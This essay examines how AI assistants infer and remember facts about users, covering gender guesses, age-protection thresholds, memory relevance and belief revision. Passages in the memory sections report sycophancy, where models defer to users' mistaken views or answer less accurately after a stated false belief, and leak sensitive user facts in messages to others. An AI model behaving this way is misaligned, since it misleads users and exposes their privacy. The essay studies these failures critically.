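By that second test, a question about knitting is weak evidence that a particular user is a woman, because it would need no explanation if the user were a man. A user who writes "I'm a woman" gives much stronger evidence, because the statement would need an explanation if it were false.

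*Statistical Evidence* (2022), a law review article, takes the opposite position, arguing that courts shouldn't discount statistics and that statistics alone should be enough even for a criminal conviction. Arithmetic lends this some support. A court that fined all 500 spectators would wrongly fine 25 of them, while a court that decided 500 bus cases on the witness's word would get about 100 wrong. Bolinger answers that the witness's mistakes would fall on both companies, whereas market share would make the larger company pay for every unexplained accident. That is a good reason to prefer the witness, but it concerns who bears the errors rather than their number.

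### The case for following the evidence

Enoch and Spectre deny that beliefs themselves ever wrong anyone. They see why the examples suggest otherwise, but think the wrong lies in something closely connected to the belief, such as the request for a drink, the failure to look for more evidence, or a racist attitude behind the inference.

Enoch and Spectre's main objection to Basu and Schroeder concerns partial confidence. Suppose the spouse goes from 10 to 80 percent confident that their partner has been drinking, but stops short of concluding it. The partner would still be hurt, for much the same reason. Similarly, a guest who thinks someone "probably" works for the caterer is hardly better than one who is sure. A higher standard for outright belief doesn't help in these cases, because 80 percent may be what the evidence supports. The philosopher Sarah Moss has argued that moral encroachment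 should cover degrees of confidence too, but Enoch and Spectre doubt that a moral reason can justify confidence that leaves out relevant evidence.

For a memory system, the objection means that changing "User is a woman" to "User is probably a woman" may not remove the complaint. But perhaps someone who is confident without being certain wrongs nobody as long as they stay open to correction. If a guest thinks it 80 percent likely that someone is a waiter, looks for a uniform before speaking, and finds none, it is hard to say what the other person has lost.

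On a stronger version of Basu's view, morality can forbid beliefs that the evidence supports. Enoch and Spectre reply that a person who obeyed such a rule would have to think something like "The evidence shows that my friend did it, but I refuse to believe it." It is doubtful that anyone can sincerely think this while fully aware of the evidence.

*Profiling, neutrality, and social equality* argues for a compromise in which beliefs should be based only on evidence, but people can often suspend judgment, and promoting social equality is a moral reason to do so. In *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025) also let practical considerations affect what we should believe without changing how much evidence a belief requires. A memory system can easily suspend judgment by leaving the user's gender out of its records.

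### When ignoring identity does harm

Refusing to consider group differences can also hurt people. Puddifoot (2019) uses health professionals as an example of this problem. If a user asks about sudden pain in the lower abdomen, an assistant that ignores the user's sex may fail to mention ectopic pregnancy, which can be fatal.

But guessing the user's gender is a poor solution. An assistant that assumed a woman was a man because she asked about Linux would leave out the same warning. An assistant that knew its user was a man might also leave it out, even if he was a transgender man who could become pregnant. The warning matters medically to any user who could be pregnant, and the assistant can raise that possibility with anyone.

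Moral stakes therefore don't always favor caution. Bolinger's account allows for this because it also considers the harm of failing to accept something true. *Stereotyping, Rationality, & the Cognitive Architecture of Virtue* adds that people who knew no stereotypes couldn't recognize when a stereotype had wronged someone. Similarly, a model that didn't associate knitting with women would have trouble noticing that the reply *estás lista* relied on a stereotype.

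### Three tests for implicit personalization

*Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil and colleagues, 2024) applies moral philosophy directly to assistants. It opens with the question "What color is a football?" The spelling "color" suggests that the user is American, so the answer is brown. A user who wrote "colour" would more likely mean a black and white ball.

To judge whether such tailoring is ethical, they propose questions based on three traditions:

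- Consequentialism judges an action by its results. Does the tailored answer do more good than the ordinary one, for whom, and over what period?
- Deontology judges it by duties and rights. Does using the user's background break a law, for instance on privacy or discrimination?
- Contractualism asks what people could agree to. Do people accept this use after discussion, and have users been told about it and asked for consent?

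The second question is narrower than the tradition behind it, because a legal action can still violate a duty. All three questions cover the use of a guess but not whether the evidence justifies it. An assistant that tailors its answer to a user's spelling could pass all three tests and still give the wrong answer to a user in Australia, who may use "football" to mean an Australian rules ball, which is usually red or yellow.

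The experiments, on models that are now old, show why Jin and colleagues want each use judged separately. In the first experiment, all seven models answered differently depending on whether the wording was American or British, which the researchers consider helpful. In another, the models wrote essays from prompts in standard American English, African American English and the English of second-language speakers. Lower quality for some groups would clearly be unfair. The paper reports a difference in quality for only one of the seven models, but by its own significance threshold, its published figures would show a difference for six. The differences didn't all go in the same direction.

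In the third experiment, users stated a false belief, for example that the earth is flat, and then asked about something else, such as vaccines. Seven of eight models answered less accurately than when the user had stated a true belief. For GPT-4, accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points. These less accurate answers help spread misinformation, though users may like them.

Jin and colleagues also ask how long a system stores a user's background, who else can see it, and what they might use it for. A guess that the user is American does little harm when it determines the color of a football, but if the system stores the guess, it could later affect an answer about visas.

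### Can a line of text wrong anyone?

Marušić and White (2018), in *How Can Beliefs Wrong?*, start from the expectations people have about how others think of them. If a belief can wrong someone only in a relationship where people have such expectations of each other, a line in a memory file probably can't wrong a user. The company behind the assistant could still wrong them, since it chose to build software that draws and keeps such conclusions.

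A common objection to the idea that a belief can wrong someone is that people don't control their beliefs. Basu and Schroeder dispute this, but the objection is weaker for AI systems either way, because developers can decide what their systems write to memory.

Bolinger's account is the easiest to apply to AI assistants, because acceptance can be described by its effects. An assistant that saves "User is a woman" instead of "User asked once about knitting" encourages every later model that reads the entry to treat the user's gender as settled.

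Her argument about patterns also becomes stronger. At the Cosmos Club, the harm depended on many people separately making the same inference. A single model with hundreds of millions of users can produce such a pattern alone, by repeatedly mistaking men who ask about knitting for women. Such errors can be very uneven. Llama 3.3, for example, mistook far more women for men than men for women.

### What to do with a 75 percent guess

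Suppose again that a user asks in Spanish for a knitting pattern, and that the chance that the user is a woman is 75 percent. Philosophie.ch (2022) distinguishes four views of the woman's mistake at the Cosmos Club, and suspending judgment makes a fifth. Applied to the assistant, they differ most in what they would allow if the evidence became stronger:

| View | At 75 percent | At 95 percent |
|---|---|---|
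| Only actions can wrong someone | Keep the estimate, but don't address the user as a woman if a mistake could hurt | The assistant may draw the conclusion, but must still take care in using it |
| Morality can forbid a belief that the evidence supports | Don't conclude that the user is a woman | No change, if the belief would still wrong the user |
| Statistics never justify a belief about an individual | Note that most people who ask about knitting are women, and conclude nothing about this user | No change until there is individual evidence, such as the user's own statement |
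| Moral encroachment | Use the estimate only where a mistake costs little, such as in choosing which pattern to show first | The evidence may be enough for more uses, but perhaps not for addressing the user as a woman |
| Suspend judgment | Leave the question open | Leave it open if equality still gives a reason to |

None of these views supports storing "User is a woman" as a fact when it is 75 percent likely, since a quarter of such entries would be false. Gendler's dilemma remains for an assistant that has to choose between *listo* and *lista*. If it follows the odds, every mistake falls on a user who isn't a woman, but if it ignores the odds, it makes more mistakes overall. It rarely has to choose, though, because it can usually find wording that is correct for everyone, such as *ya puedes empezar* ("you can start now").

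## When should the assistant act on a guess, ask, or leave it alone?

Whether the assistant should write *estás lista* to the user who asked for a knitting pattern depends on how likely the user is to be a woman, here 75 percent, and on how much a right or wrong guess matters to them. Let b be the benefit of a right guess, c the cost of a wrong one, and p the probability that the guess is right. Compared with not using the guess, acting on it is worth on average

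p × b − (1 − p) × c,

which is positive only when

p > c ÷ (b + c).

If a natural, correct sentence is worth 1 point more to the user than the clumsy *estás listo/a*, and a sentence with the wrong gender is worth 9 points less, the assistant should guess only when it is more than 90 percent sure of the gender (9 ÷ (1 + 9)). At 75 percent, guessing loses 1.5 points on average (0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 9), so the assistant shouldn't do it.

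The assistant also has better options than the slash. It can ask, which gets the gender right but interrupts the user. If we subtract half a point for the interruption, asking is worth 0.5. It can also write the neutral *ya puedes empezar*, which is just as natural and has no penalty.

| What the assistant does | Average value |
|---|---|
| Writes *estás lista* on a 75 percent guess | −1.5 |
| Writes *estás listo/a* | 0 |
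| Asks, then uses the right form | 0.5 |
| Writes *ya puedes empezar* | 1 |

The assistant needs more confidence to guess when it has a better alternative. If k is the burden of asking a question, guessing beats asking only when p > 1 − k ÷ (b + c), a threshold of 95 percent here. Guessing can never beat a neutral sentence that works just as well and has no downside.

These numbers are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. If using the wrong gender lost 3 points instead of 9, the threshold would be 75 percent and the guess would break even. If the assistant only has to choose which pattern to show first, a wrong guess just makes the user scroll for a moment. With c at 0.25, a probability above 20 percent would be enough.

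The formula also needs a well-calibrated p, because an overconfident model's p will exceed the threshold when it shouldn't. It also adds up gains and losses that go to different people. The women in this example each gain a little, while the men and non-binary users who knit lose a lot. Bolinger's point about repeated insults is a reason to set c higher than a single mistake would justify.

### What a question costs

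Half a point is too small a penalty for some questions. Most people would be puzzled if an assistant asked their gender before giving them a knitting pattern, and some would rather not say. The penalty should be smaller when the question is plainly about the task. If a parent asks how much fever medicine to give a child, the assistant should ask the child's weight, because the dose depends on it, a wrong guess could be dangerous, and the parent can answer in seconds.

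In a since-replaced version of the Model Spec, its public guidelines for model behavior, OpenAI (2025) told its models to consider which actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. Anthropic is more specific about the order, telling Claude in its published standing instructions, *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), to try to address even an ambiguous query before asking for clarification.

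A question is less of a burden if the assistant answers first, because the user already has something useful and can ignore the question. An assistant could give a sweater pattern in several sizes and then ask for a chest measurement, and it would never need to know the user's gender. With the fever medicine, though, the assistant couldn't answer first without guessing.

### When a weak guess about age is enough

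For age, the costs can run the other way. Let p now be the probability that the user is a child. Suppose that treating a child as an adult is 20 times as bad as treating an adult as a child. Protection is then worthwhile when

20 × p > 1 × (1 − p),

that is, when p is above 1 ÷ 21, or about 5 percent. Of 100 users who are each 5 percent likely to be children, the assistant would restrict 95 adults in order to protect 5 children. Anyone who finds that unacceptable is in effect saying that the ratio should be lower than 20.

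The ratio also depends on the topic. Treating a child as an adult does little harm when the question is about algebra, but a great deal when the user wants sexual role play. An assistant can be strict about some requests and relaxed about others without determining the user's age.

OpenAI has built a system on this asymmetry. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced a model that predicts whether a ChatGPT account belongs to a minor. If OpenAI isn't confident about someone's age, or has incomplete information, it defaults to the under-18 experience. ChatGPT then takes extra care with subjects such as self-harm, sexualized role play, dangerous activities and body image. When the system knows nothing about an account, p is the base rate of minors on the service. With a threshold of 5 percent, any service where more than one user in 20 is a minor would therefore have to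 start every new account in teen mode.

The announcement doesn't give OpenAI's threshold or an error rate, and the evidence on misclassified adults is anecdotal. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults stuck in teen mode. Many were bothered less by the extra step than by being misread and then having to hand over more personal details. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) reported that YouTube's earlier, similar system had wrongly caught "countless" adult accounts, but gave no number.

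OpenAI's system probably underestimates some people's ages and overestimates others'. The models studied by Zaman and Garimella and by Lee made both kinds of error, but neither study tested OpenAI's system.

Adults can leave teen mode by giving an ID or a selfie to Persona, an outside company. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona deletes the image within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age prediction. OpenAI then stops running its own prediction on the account. A selfie can therefore replace OpenAI's guess about age with a guess based on the person's face. Some adults have no ID, and a transgender adult may have one that shows a former name. For them the harm of a false alarm is greater than 1, and a fair threshold would take that into account.

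Anthropic, by contrast, tells Claude to assume that the user is "a capable adult" unless it "suspects it's talking with a minor", in which case it should keep the conversation age-appropriate. Claude therefore treats a user who gives no hint of their age as an adult, while ChatGPT may treat the same user as a teenager. Anthropic doesn't define how strong the suspicion has to be, so the two assistants may treat users who do give hints in much the same way.

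Anthropic also lets Claude use a guess about a user's age to be more careful, but not less careful. When a request involves content directed at a minor, Claude must not assume that the user is also a minor, since that could make the request look safer than it is. This limit makes sense because too little caution is a much worse mistake here than too much.

### Inferring the need instead of the identity

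Suppose a user reads an explanation of inflation and writes, "sorry, I still don't get it, a percentage of what?" The user could be a child, an adult who left school early, or a surgeon who has never thought about prices. If the probabilities are 25, 35 and 40 percent, no guess about who this is comes anywhere near a 90 percent threshold. But almost anyone who writes this wants a simpler explanation. The probability of the need is

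P(need) = sum over identities of P(identity) × P(need | identity),

and if a simpler explanation would help 90 percent of each group, the answer is 90 percent whatever the mix. The assistant gains nothing by working out which group the user belongs to.

Guessing only that the user wants a simpler explanation also does less harm if it is wrong. A user who wanted something else can say so, and the simpler explanation ends with the topic. The belief "User has little education" would affect more than that one explanation. The assistant might choose childish examples, and if it saved the belief, it might simplify an answer about contract law six months later for someone who drafts contracts.

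The method works only if the evidence for the need comes from the request. An assistant that decides a user needs reassurance because she seems to be a woman is still guessing about her identity. When the need depends on a fact about the person, as with the dose for a child, the assistant has to ask.

### Distress and disability

A user who writes that everything has felt pointless for weeks might be depressed, grieving or exhausted. Anthropic tells Claude not to name a diagnosis that the person hasn't disclosed, but allows it to describe what they are going through and to suggest a doctor or therapist. The threshold explains why one message can justify the suggestion but not the diagnosis. An unneeded suggestion does little harm, while a missed crisis could end in death. If missing a crisis is 99 times as bad as making an unneeded suggestion, a 1 percent chance of a crisis is enough to justify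 the suggestion. A diagnosis adds almost nothing to the suggestion, and a wrong one could mislead or hurt the user.

A precaution that takes something away from the user is harder to justify. If someone mentions a painful experience and then asks for information that could be used for self-harm, Claude is supposed to withhold it and respond to the distress. If Claude did this whenever the chance of risk was at least 1 percent, it could refuse 99 people with ordinary reasons to ask for each person at risk. Whether that is right depends on how much the 99 need the answer and whether refusing protects the person at risk, and a formula can't determine either.

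Anthropic's instructions are also in tension here. Claude should avoid making claims about anyone's mental state, but if it notices signs that a person is unknowingly losing touch with reality, it should share its concerns openly. It is hard to share such concerns without making some claim about the person's mental state.

What an assistant remembers can change how it reads feelings. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a test of emotional understanding that psychologists use on people. In one question, Kevin unexpectedly gets a promotion, and the right answer is joy. The researchers put a profile of the user in the model's memory, describing someone either with or without money and connections. The profile had nothing to do with Kevin, but accuracy changed significantly for 11 of the models, nearly always for the worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy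 fell from 91 percent to 80 percent with an advantaged user and 77 percent with a disadvantaged one.

Fang and colleagues emphasize the gap between the two kinds of user. It was significant for seven models, and in six of them the advantaged user got more accurate answers, by 1 to 5 percentage points. For several models, though, adding either profile reduced accuracy by more than the gap between the two. Llama 3.2 90B lost 20 points with the advantaged profile and fewer than 3 more with the disadvantaged one. Some of that loss may have occurred because irrelevant text of any kind can distract a model. The models are now old, and questions about a stranger's feelings are a poor substitute for a conversation in which users describe their own.

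Disability raises the opposite problem, because many needs don't show in a message. Typing errors can come from a tremor, dyslexia or a small phone, and an assistant can work out the intended words without deciding which. But a wheelchair user who asks for a good restaurant gives the assistant no basis for a guess, and asking every user about their mobility would be tiresome and intrusive. The assistant can instead mention whether the entrance has steps, which gives everyone else only half a line more to read.

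If the user has said they use a wheelchair, the assistant should use that fact when it recommends restaurants, because otherwise they have to repeat it every time. It shouldn't simplify its explanations for them or steer them toward desk jobs. A request for the best hiking trails in a region is less clear. If the assistant silently leaves out steep trails, it hides options from a user who may be planning for a friend or have an all-terrain chair. It can instead mark the accessible routes and list the others too.

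### What developers' rules say about memory

OpenAI published the current Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need to understand people's intentions well enough to handle situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the Model Spec's new subsection "consider context carefully" covers how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. On that description, the model should weigh a memory, which may turn out not to matter.

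OpenAI also removed most of its detailed rules on style. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out that style should now depend more on users' preferences. This gives the model more reason to infer those preferences. KIberblick also notes OpenAI's caveat that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The commentator Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

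Anthropic's core instructions mention memory only as a setting that users can switch on or off, but they strictly forbid Claude from using a name that the person hasn't given, including one inferred from an email address or username. Anthropic's reason is that a name is a claim about who someone is, which Claude can't verify. The rule protects a transgender user whose email address still contains a former name, but not one who told Claude that name years ago and has since changed it.

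### When a true memory makes the answer worse

An assistant also has to decide when to use things it knows for certain, and most models do this badly. Pulipaka and colleagues reported a median failure rate of 53 percent for irrelevant memories. Each model answered every question three times, and a case counted as a failure if any answer was bad. Since a failed case can contain one to three bad answers, a model with the median score gave bad answers between 18 and 53 percent of the time.

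A control experiment suggests that the content of the memories mattered, not just their presence. Randomly swapping memories between cases made failures 2 to 12 times rarer. Memories about education intruded most often when the question was about health. Models also applied the user's traits to other people in the question.

One remedy is to give the model only the memories that resemble the question. Pulipaka and colleagues scored each memory's similarity to the question and discarded those below a cutoff. When they raised the cutoff from 0 to 60 percent, failures caused by irrelevant memories fell from 50 percent to zero, and sycophancy, in which the model agrees with the user at the expense of the facts, fell from 88 to 14 percent. But failures to use a relevant memory rose from 20 to 97 percent. When another model chose the memories instead, failures caused by irrelevant memories fell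 from 50 to 31 percent and failures to use relevant ones rose from 19 to 27 percent. Sycophancy barely changed, which is understandable because a user's opinion about a topic is relevant to a question on that topic even when the opinion is wrong.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) shows another reason why similarity is a poor guide. Some of its 1,700 test questions resemble a user's interests without being about them. For these, one memory system retrieved entries that were on average about 80 percent similar to the question, and the models used them when they shouldn't have.

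Other questions had no connection to the user. If someone often talks about cooking and then asks how HTTP differs from HTTPS, the answer shouldn't mention cooking. On a scale where 100 means no unnecessary personal references, GPT-4o mini scored 99.9 on such questions without memory, 78 with a simple system that retrieves old messages, and 38 with a more complex one that summarizes the user. Across all the models and memory systems, adding memory lowered overall scores by 26 to 61 percent.

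The comparison itself accounts for some of that fall, because a model without memories can't mention the user's kitchen. The test also penalizes similar answers, which a user with one great passion might welcome. The models date from 2024 and 2025. Still, Hu and colleagues tried five fixes, and none solved the problem. The most helpful ones improved scores by up to 20 percent but reduced scores on a separate test of recall by up to 8.5 percent. People seem to find this judgment much easier. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) reports that mainstream models trailed people by 40 to 90 percent in accuracy at deciding whether and how to apply a remembered preference.

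### Remembered opinions

The way a system condenses a conversation can turn an opinion into something the model defers to. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, generated conversations in which a user defends a mistaken view, and then had models answer a multiple-choice question on the same subject. They measured

sycophancy = answers that switch to the user's wrong option ÷ answers that were right without any conversation.

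GPT-5.2 switched its answer on 5.7 percent of moral questions when it saw the full conversation, and on 41 percent when it saw only what Mem0, a popular memory system, had extracted from that conversation. With two other memory systems, the rates were 34 and 18 percent. The effect was much smaller on science questions, where the rate rose from 1.1 percent to at most 3.7 percent.

The full conversation did less harm because it included what the assistant said. Mem0 mainly stores what the user says, so it made almost no difference whether the assistant had supported the mistaken view or argued against it. But if the user had accepted the correction, the rate fell from 42 to 7 percent. Bensal and colleagues then replaced the extracted snippets with a short summary of what both the user and the assistant said, which reduced sycophancy on moral questions from 41 to 13 percent and slightly improved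 the model's score on a recall test. A warning that memories may contain misconceptions reduced sycophancy only to 27 percent.

Agreeing with a user's values on a moral question can be reasonable, but here it was usually a mistake because the questions came from a collection that left out controversial norms. The conversations were synthetic, and the summaries couldn't replace old information, so they would probably get worse as a history grew. But the result supports storing a user's claims as beliefs rather than facts. "User believes that antibiotics cure colds, and the assistant disagreed" is safer to store than "Antibiotics cure colds", and it records the conversation more accurately.

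### Private facts in messages to other people

A true memory can do a different kind of harm when the assistant writes to someone else. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) had five recent models answer routine messages for invented users, such as a travel coordinator's question about a hotel booking. Each user's memory contained records pointing to one sensitive fact, such as diabetes, pregnancy, religion or money trouble. The researchers counted only cases in which the task could be done without that fact.

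In their example, the assistant asks for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. It never mentions diabetes, but the coordinator can work it out. To measure this, Huang and colleagues gave only the reply to another model and had it guess private facts about the sender. They then subtracted the lucky guesses:

inferred leakage = share guessed with the sensitive records in memory − share guessed without them.

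The table shows how often a reply named the fact and how often the other model's first guess was right, before and after an instruction not to overshare.

| Model | Named (%) | Guessed (%) | Named, with instruction (%) | Guessed, with instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 21.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1 | 23.5 | 0.9 | 14.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7 | 16.6 | 0.0 | 13.0 |
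| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0 | 53.7 | 2.9 | 23.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2 | 59.7 | 14.7 | 33.4 |

With the instruction, three of the models almost never named the fact, but recipients could still often infer it. The instruction hardly affected how well the models did the task. GPT-6.1 Sol met all the necessary requirements in 95.1 percent of cases without it and 94.8 percent with it, so the task hadn't required most of the revealing details. Removing the name of the condition from memory also made little difference. With the instruction, the guesser was right about GPT-6.1 Sol's users 21.0 percent of the time when most of the records named the condition and 20.6 percent when none did.

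These rates are close to a worst case. A case counted as a leak if any of five replies gave the fact away, and the recipient was a capable model told to look for secrets. A hotel clerk sees one reply and probably doesn't think about it, but a colleague who organizes the trip might work out the fact and can't forget it afterward.

The results also suggest that stating a need instead of an identity doesn't always protect the user's privacy. Offering the user low-salt recipes reveals nothing new to them, but asking their employer for low-salt meals suggests high blood pressure. Huang and colleagues propose asking whether the room has a refrigerator without saying what it is for, and getting the user's approval before sending anything that could still give the fact away. By the reasoning behind the threshold, the assistant should ask for that approval, because asking takes a few seconds and the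 disclosure would be permanent. Some needs can't be stated discreetly, such as a kosher meal, which reveals the user's religion to most recipients of the request. Only the user can decide whether the meal is worth the disclosure.

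## How should a stored belief change when new evidence arrives?

Suppose an assistant records in March that a user is vegetarian, and in September the user mentions the trout they cooked last week. Either the user has changed their diet or the assistant misunderstood them in March. The entry "User is vegetarian" is now wrong in both cases. If the diet changed, the restaurants the assistant recommended in spring were good suggestions at the time. If the assistant misunderstood, it has been basing its food recommendations on a mistake for six months, and anything else it concluded from the entry is doubtful too.

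### Revising and updating

The dominant logical theory of such changes is AGM, which Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published in 1985. It represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that includes everything that follows from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* describes three ways to change K:

- Expansion, K + p, adds the sentence p and removes nothing.
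- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other sentences that p no longer follows from the rest.
- Revision, K * p, adds p and removes what conflicts with it.

Revision combines the other two operations. With ¬p for "not p",

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

If the assistant believes that a user lives alone and learns that they have a flatmate, it drops the belief that they live alone and then adds that they have a flatmate. If new information doesn't conflict with its existing beliefs, the assistant adds it without removing anything.

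AGM, a theory of belief revision, requires the revised beliefs to include the new sentence. An assistant can follow that rule only after it has worked out that the sentence is about the user and that the user means it. The theory leaves open which old beliefs to remove. If memory contains "User is vegetarian" and "Vegetarians don't eat fish", then adding "User eats fish" creates a contradiction, which the assistant can resolve by dropping either of the old entries. A memory system therefore needs to rank its entries. Knowing where each entry came from can help, since the system should normally drop a guess before it drops something the user said.

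AGM's recovery postulate would cause trouble in a memory system. Under this postulate, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the most debated topics in the field, removing a belief and then putting it back restores all the original beliefs. Suppose a user pastes in a short story whose narrator has a daughter, and the system records "User has a daughter". The user explains that the story was fiction, so the system removes "User has a child" and, with it, "User has a daughter". If the user mentions their child months later, the system would restore the fictional daughter too. The postulate doesn't hold for theories that work with a plain list of sentences, and memory entries are such a list, so a memory system can avoid the problem.

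AGM also suits corrections better than updates. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), Katsuno and Mendelzon use "revision" for new information about a world that has stayed the same, and "update" for new information about a world that has changed. They argue that the AGM rules need drastic changes to describe update.

Suppose an assistant knows that a user has exactly one pet, either a cat or a dog. If the user writes "my dog is barking", the assistant can conclude that the pet is a dog and that there is no cat. If the user writes "I adopted a dog yesterday", the assistant also learns that the user has a dog, but the earlier pet could still be either, so the user may have a cat as well.

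*A Knowledge-Based Framework for Belief Change, Part II* (1994) objects that this account of update depends on several strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI. A more basic difficulty for an assistant is deciding which kind of change has occurred. If a user mentions eating trout last week, for example, that doesn't show whether their diet has changed or the stored belief about it was already wrong.

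### One entry, three later messages

Suppose the user wrote in March, "I'm vegetarian, what can I cook tonight?" The system stored this as a stated fact, with its date. The right response to a later message depends on what that message is about:

| Later message | What it shows | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| "I need a steak recipe for my father's birthday" | What the father likes | Leave the entry alone |
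| "I've started eating fish" | The diet has changed | Mark the old entry as true until now, and add that the user eats fish |
| "I never said I was vegetarian" | The entry was a mistake | Withdraw it, together with whatever rested on it |

If the system treated the steak as a contradiction, it would discard something the user said because of evidence about someone else. Eating fish is a real change, but a small one. If the system replaced the entry with "User is not vegetarian", the assistant might suggest a steakhouse to someone who still avoids meat. Storing the user's own words, "has started eating fish", avoids this.

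Taken literally, the last message denies only that the user said they were vegetarian. If the system recorded where the entry came from, it can look up the message from March. If the user was asking for a vegetarian lasagne for guests, the system inferred too much and should leave the user's diet blank. If the message does contain the words "I'm vegetarian", the user may have been joking, or someone else may have been using the account. The system should still stop relying on the entry, because users know what they eat, and the assistant can ask when it next matters.

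### When other beliefs rest on the one that falls

An inference can support further inferences. Suppose a user has asked about knitting and mentioned a daughter, and the assistant's memory now contains these entries:

| Entry | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| User asked for a knitting pattern | The user's message |
| User has a daughter | The user's message |
| User is a woman | The knitting |
| User is a mother | "Woman" and the daughter |
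| User may like a mothers' group | "Mother" |

The user then writes, "as a dad, I find the school run exhausting." If the system deletes only "User is a woman", the assistant may still recommend the mothers' group. Truth maintenance, which the computer scientist Jon Doyle described in 1979, is designed to prevent this. The program stores every belief with its reasons, and when it withdraws a belief, it also withdraws any other belief that has no reasons left. Here it withdraws the last three entries but keeps those about the knitting and the daughter, because the user mentioned both.

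The system's reasons for its beliefs must not be circular. If it counted "woman" as evidence for "mother" and also "mother" as evidence for "woman", it would keep both entries even after all the other evidence for them was gone.

The system can store what the user said, "Dad", and treat "man" as very likely but not certain, since some transgender women are still "Dad" to their children. It should delete "User is a woman" in any case, because knitting never justified storing it.

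Biringa, Yannul and colleagues (2026), in *Stashbird*, built a memory system that does part of this. It keeps a set P(x) of the conversations that support each record x. When someone deletes a conversation d, the system computes

P(x) ← P(x) without d,

and removes x if the set is now empty. In 263 test deletions, it removed every relation that had lost its support and kept every one that still had some. Deleting only the conversation left all the unsupported relations in place, while deleting everything connected to the conversation destroyed hundreds of well-supported ones.

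Stashbird also handles corrections, keeping the earlier version as history. It reached the right final state in all 20 test sequences of updates, compared with 8 when the researchers turned this function off. But the researchers supplied the extracted facts and the rule for identifying conflicts, so the tests measured how well Stashbird updates stored facts, not how well it understands a conversation. Stashbird links conversations to facts but doesn't link one inference to another, so replacing "woman" would not by itself remove "mother".

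### When nobody announces the change

Users seldom tell an assistant that one of its memories is out of date. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, wrote 400 scenarios in which a later remark undermines an earlier one without mentioning it. In one of them, a user who cycles to work every day later says that they broke a leg playing basketball. The researchers placed both conversations among unrelated ones, up to 150,000 tokens in all, and tested three things:

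- whether the model recognizes the change when asked directly, for example whether the user still cycles to work;
- whether it rejects a request that assumes nothing has changed, such as a maintenance plan for the bike the user "rides every day";
- whether it takes the change into account unprompted, for example when the user asks for a commuting plan.

Some scenarios change a single attribute, as when a user who lives in Seattle sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. Others have an indirect effect, as when the broken leg affects the commute. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for single-attribute changes, then for indirect ones. LightMem is an existing memory system, and CUPMEM is the researchers' own.

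| System | Recognizes the change | Rejects the old assumption | Acts on the change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o mini with LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMEM | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

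Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, which nearly always recognized a single-attribute change when asked, usually went along with a request that ignored the change. Some of these failures are debatable. A user with a broken leg may still want a maintenance plan for their bike. In another scenario, a user who has grown used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in their boot after the dry heat drove it indoors. The test treats this as proof that the user no longer lives in Portland, but they could be on holiday. The scorpion is a reason to doubt the stored address, but the assistant should ask before replacing it. The researchers also generated the scenarios to be difficult, so the scores don't show how often assistants miss such changes in everyday use.

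LightMem's records show that when the new remark arrived, the system found the matching old entry 60.5 percent of the time, but marked only 3.3 percent of these entries for an update. It left the rest unchanged, so both versions stayed in memory. Similarly, no model in MirageBench's small pilot withdrew an inference that a later message had contradicted.

CUPMEM does this when it writes to memory. For each new conversation, it looks for old entries that the new information could affect, including entries on other subjects, and labels each one as still valid, outdated, replaced or unknown. The model then answers only from entries that are still valid. "Unknown" is the right label for the cyclist's commute and the Portland address, because the system no longer has a reason to believe the old entry but hasn't learned what is true now. CUPMEM was much better than any other system at rejecting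 outdated assumptions, but it acted on the change unprompted less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro without any memory system.

Models scored higher on *AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a less adversarial test based on 2,500 real chat histories. Each model had to update a list of memories after a new conversation. GPT-5.2 did best, with an F1 score of 0.78, not far below the 0.84 agreement between two human annotators. However, GPT-5.2 had also written the new conversations, which may have helped it.

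The same test measured whether models could keep role play separate from facts about the user, for example by leaving a character's schooling out of the user's résumé. GPT-4.1 mini succeeded 26 percent of the time without a memory system, and no more than 22 percent with any of the seven systems tested. A memory system should correct an entry that began as fiction, but one that treats every conflict between old and new information as a change over time will instead record that the user used to be a student.

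### When an old memory is worse than none

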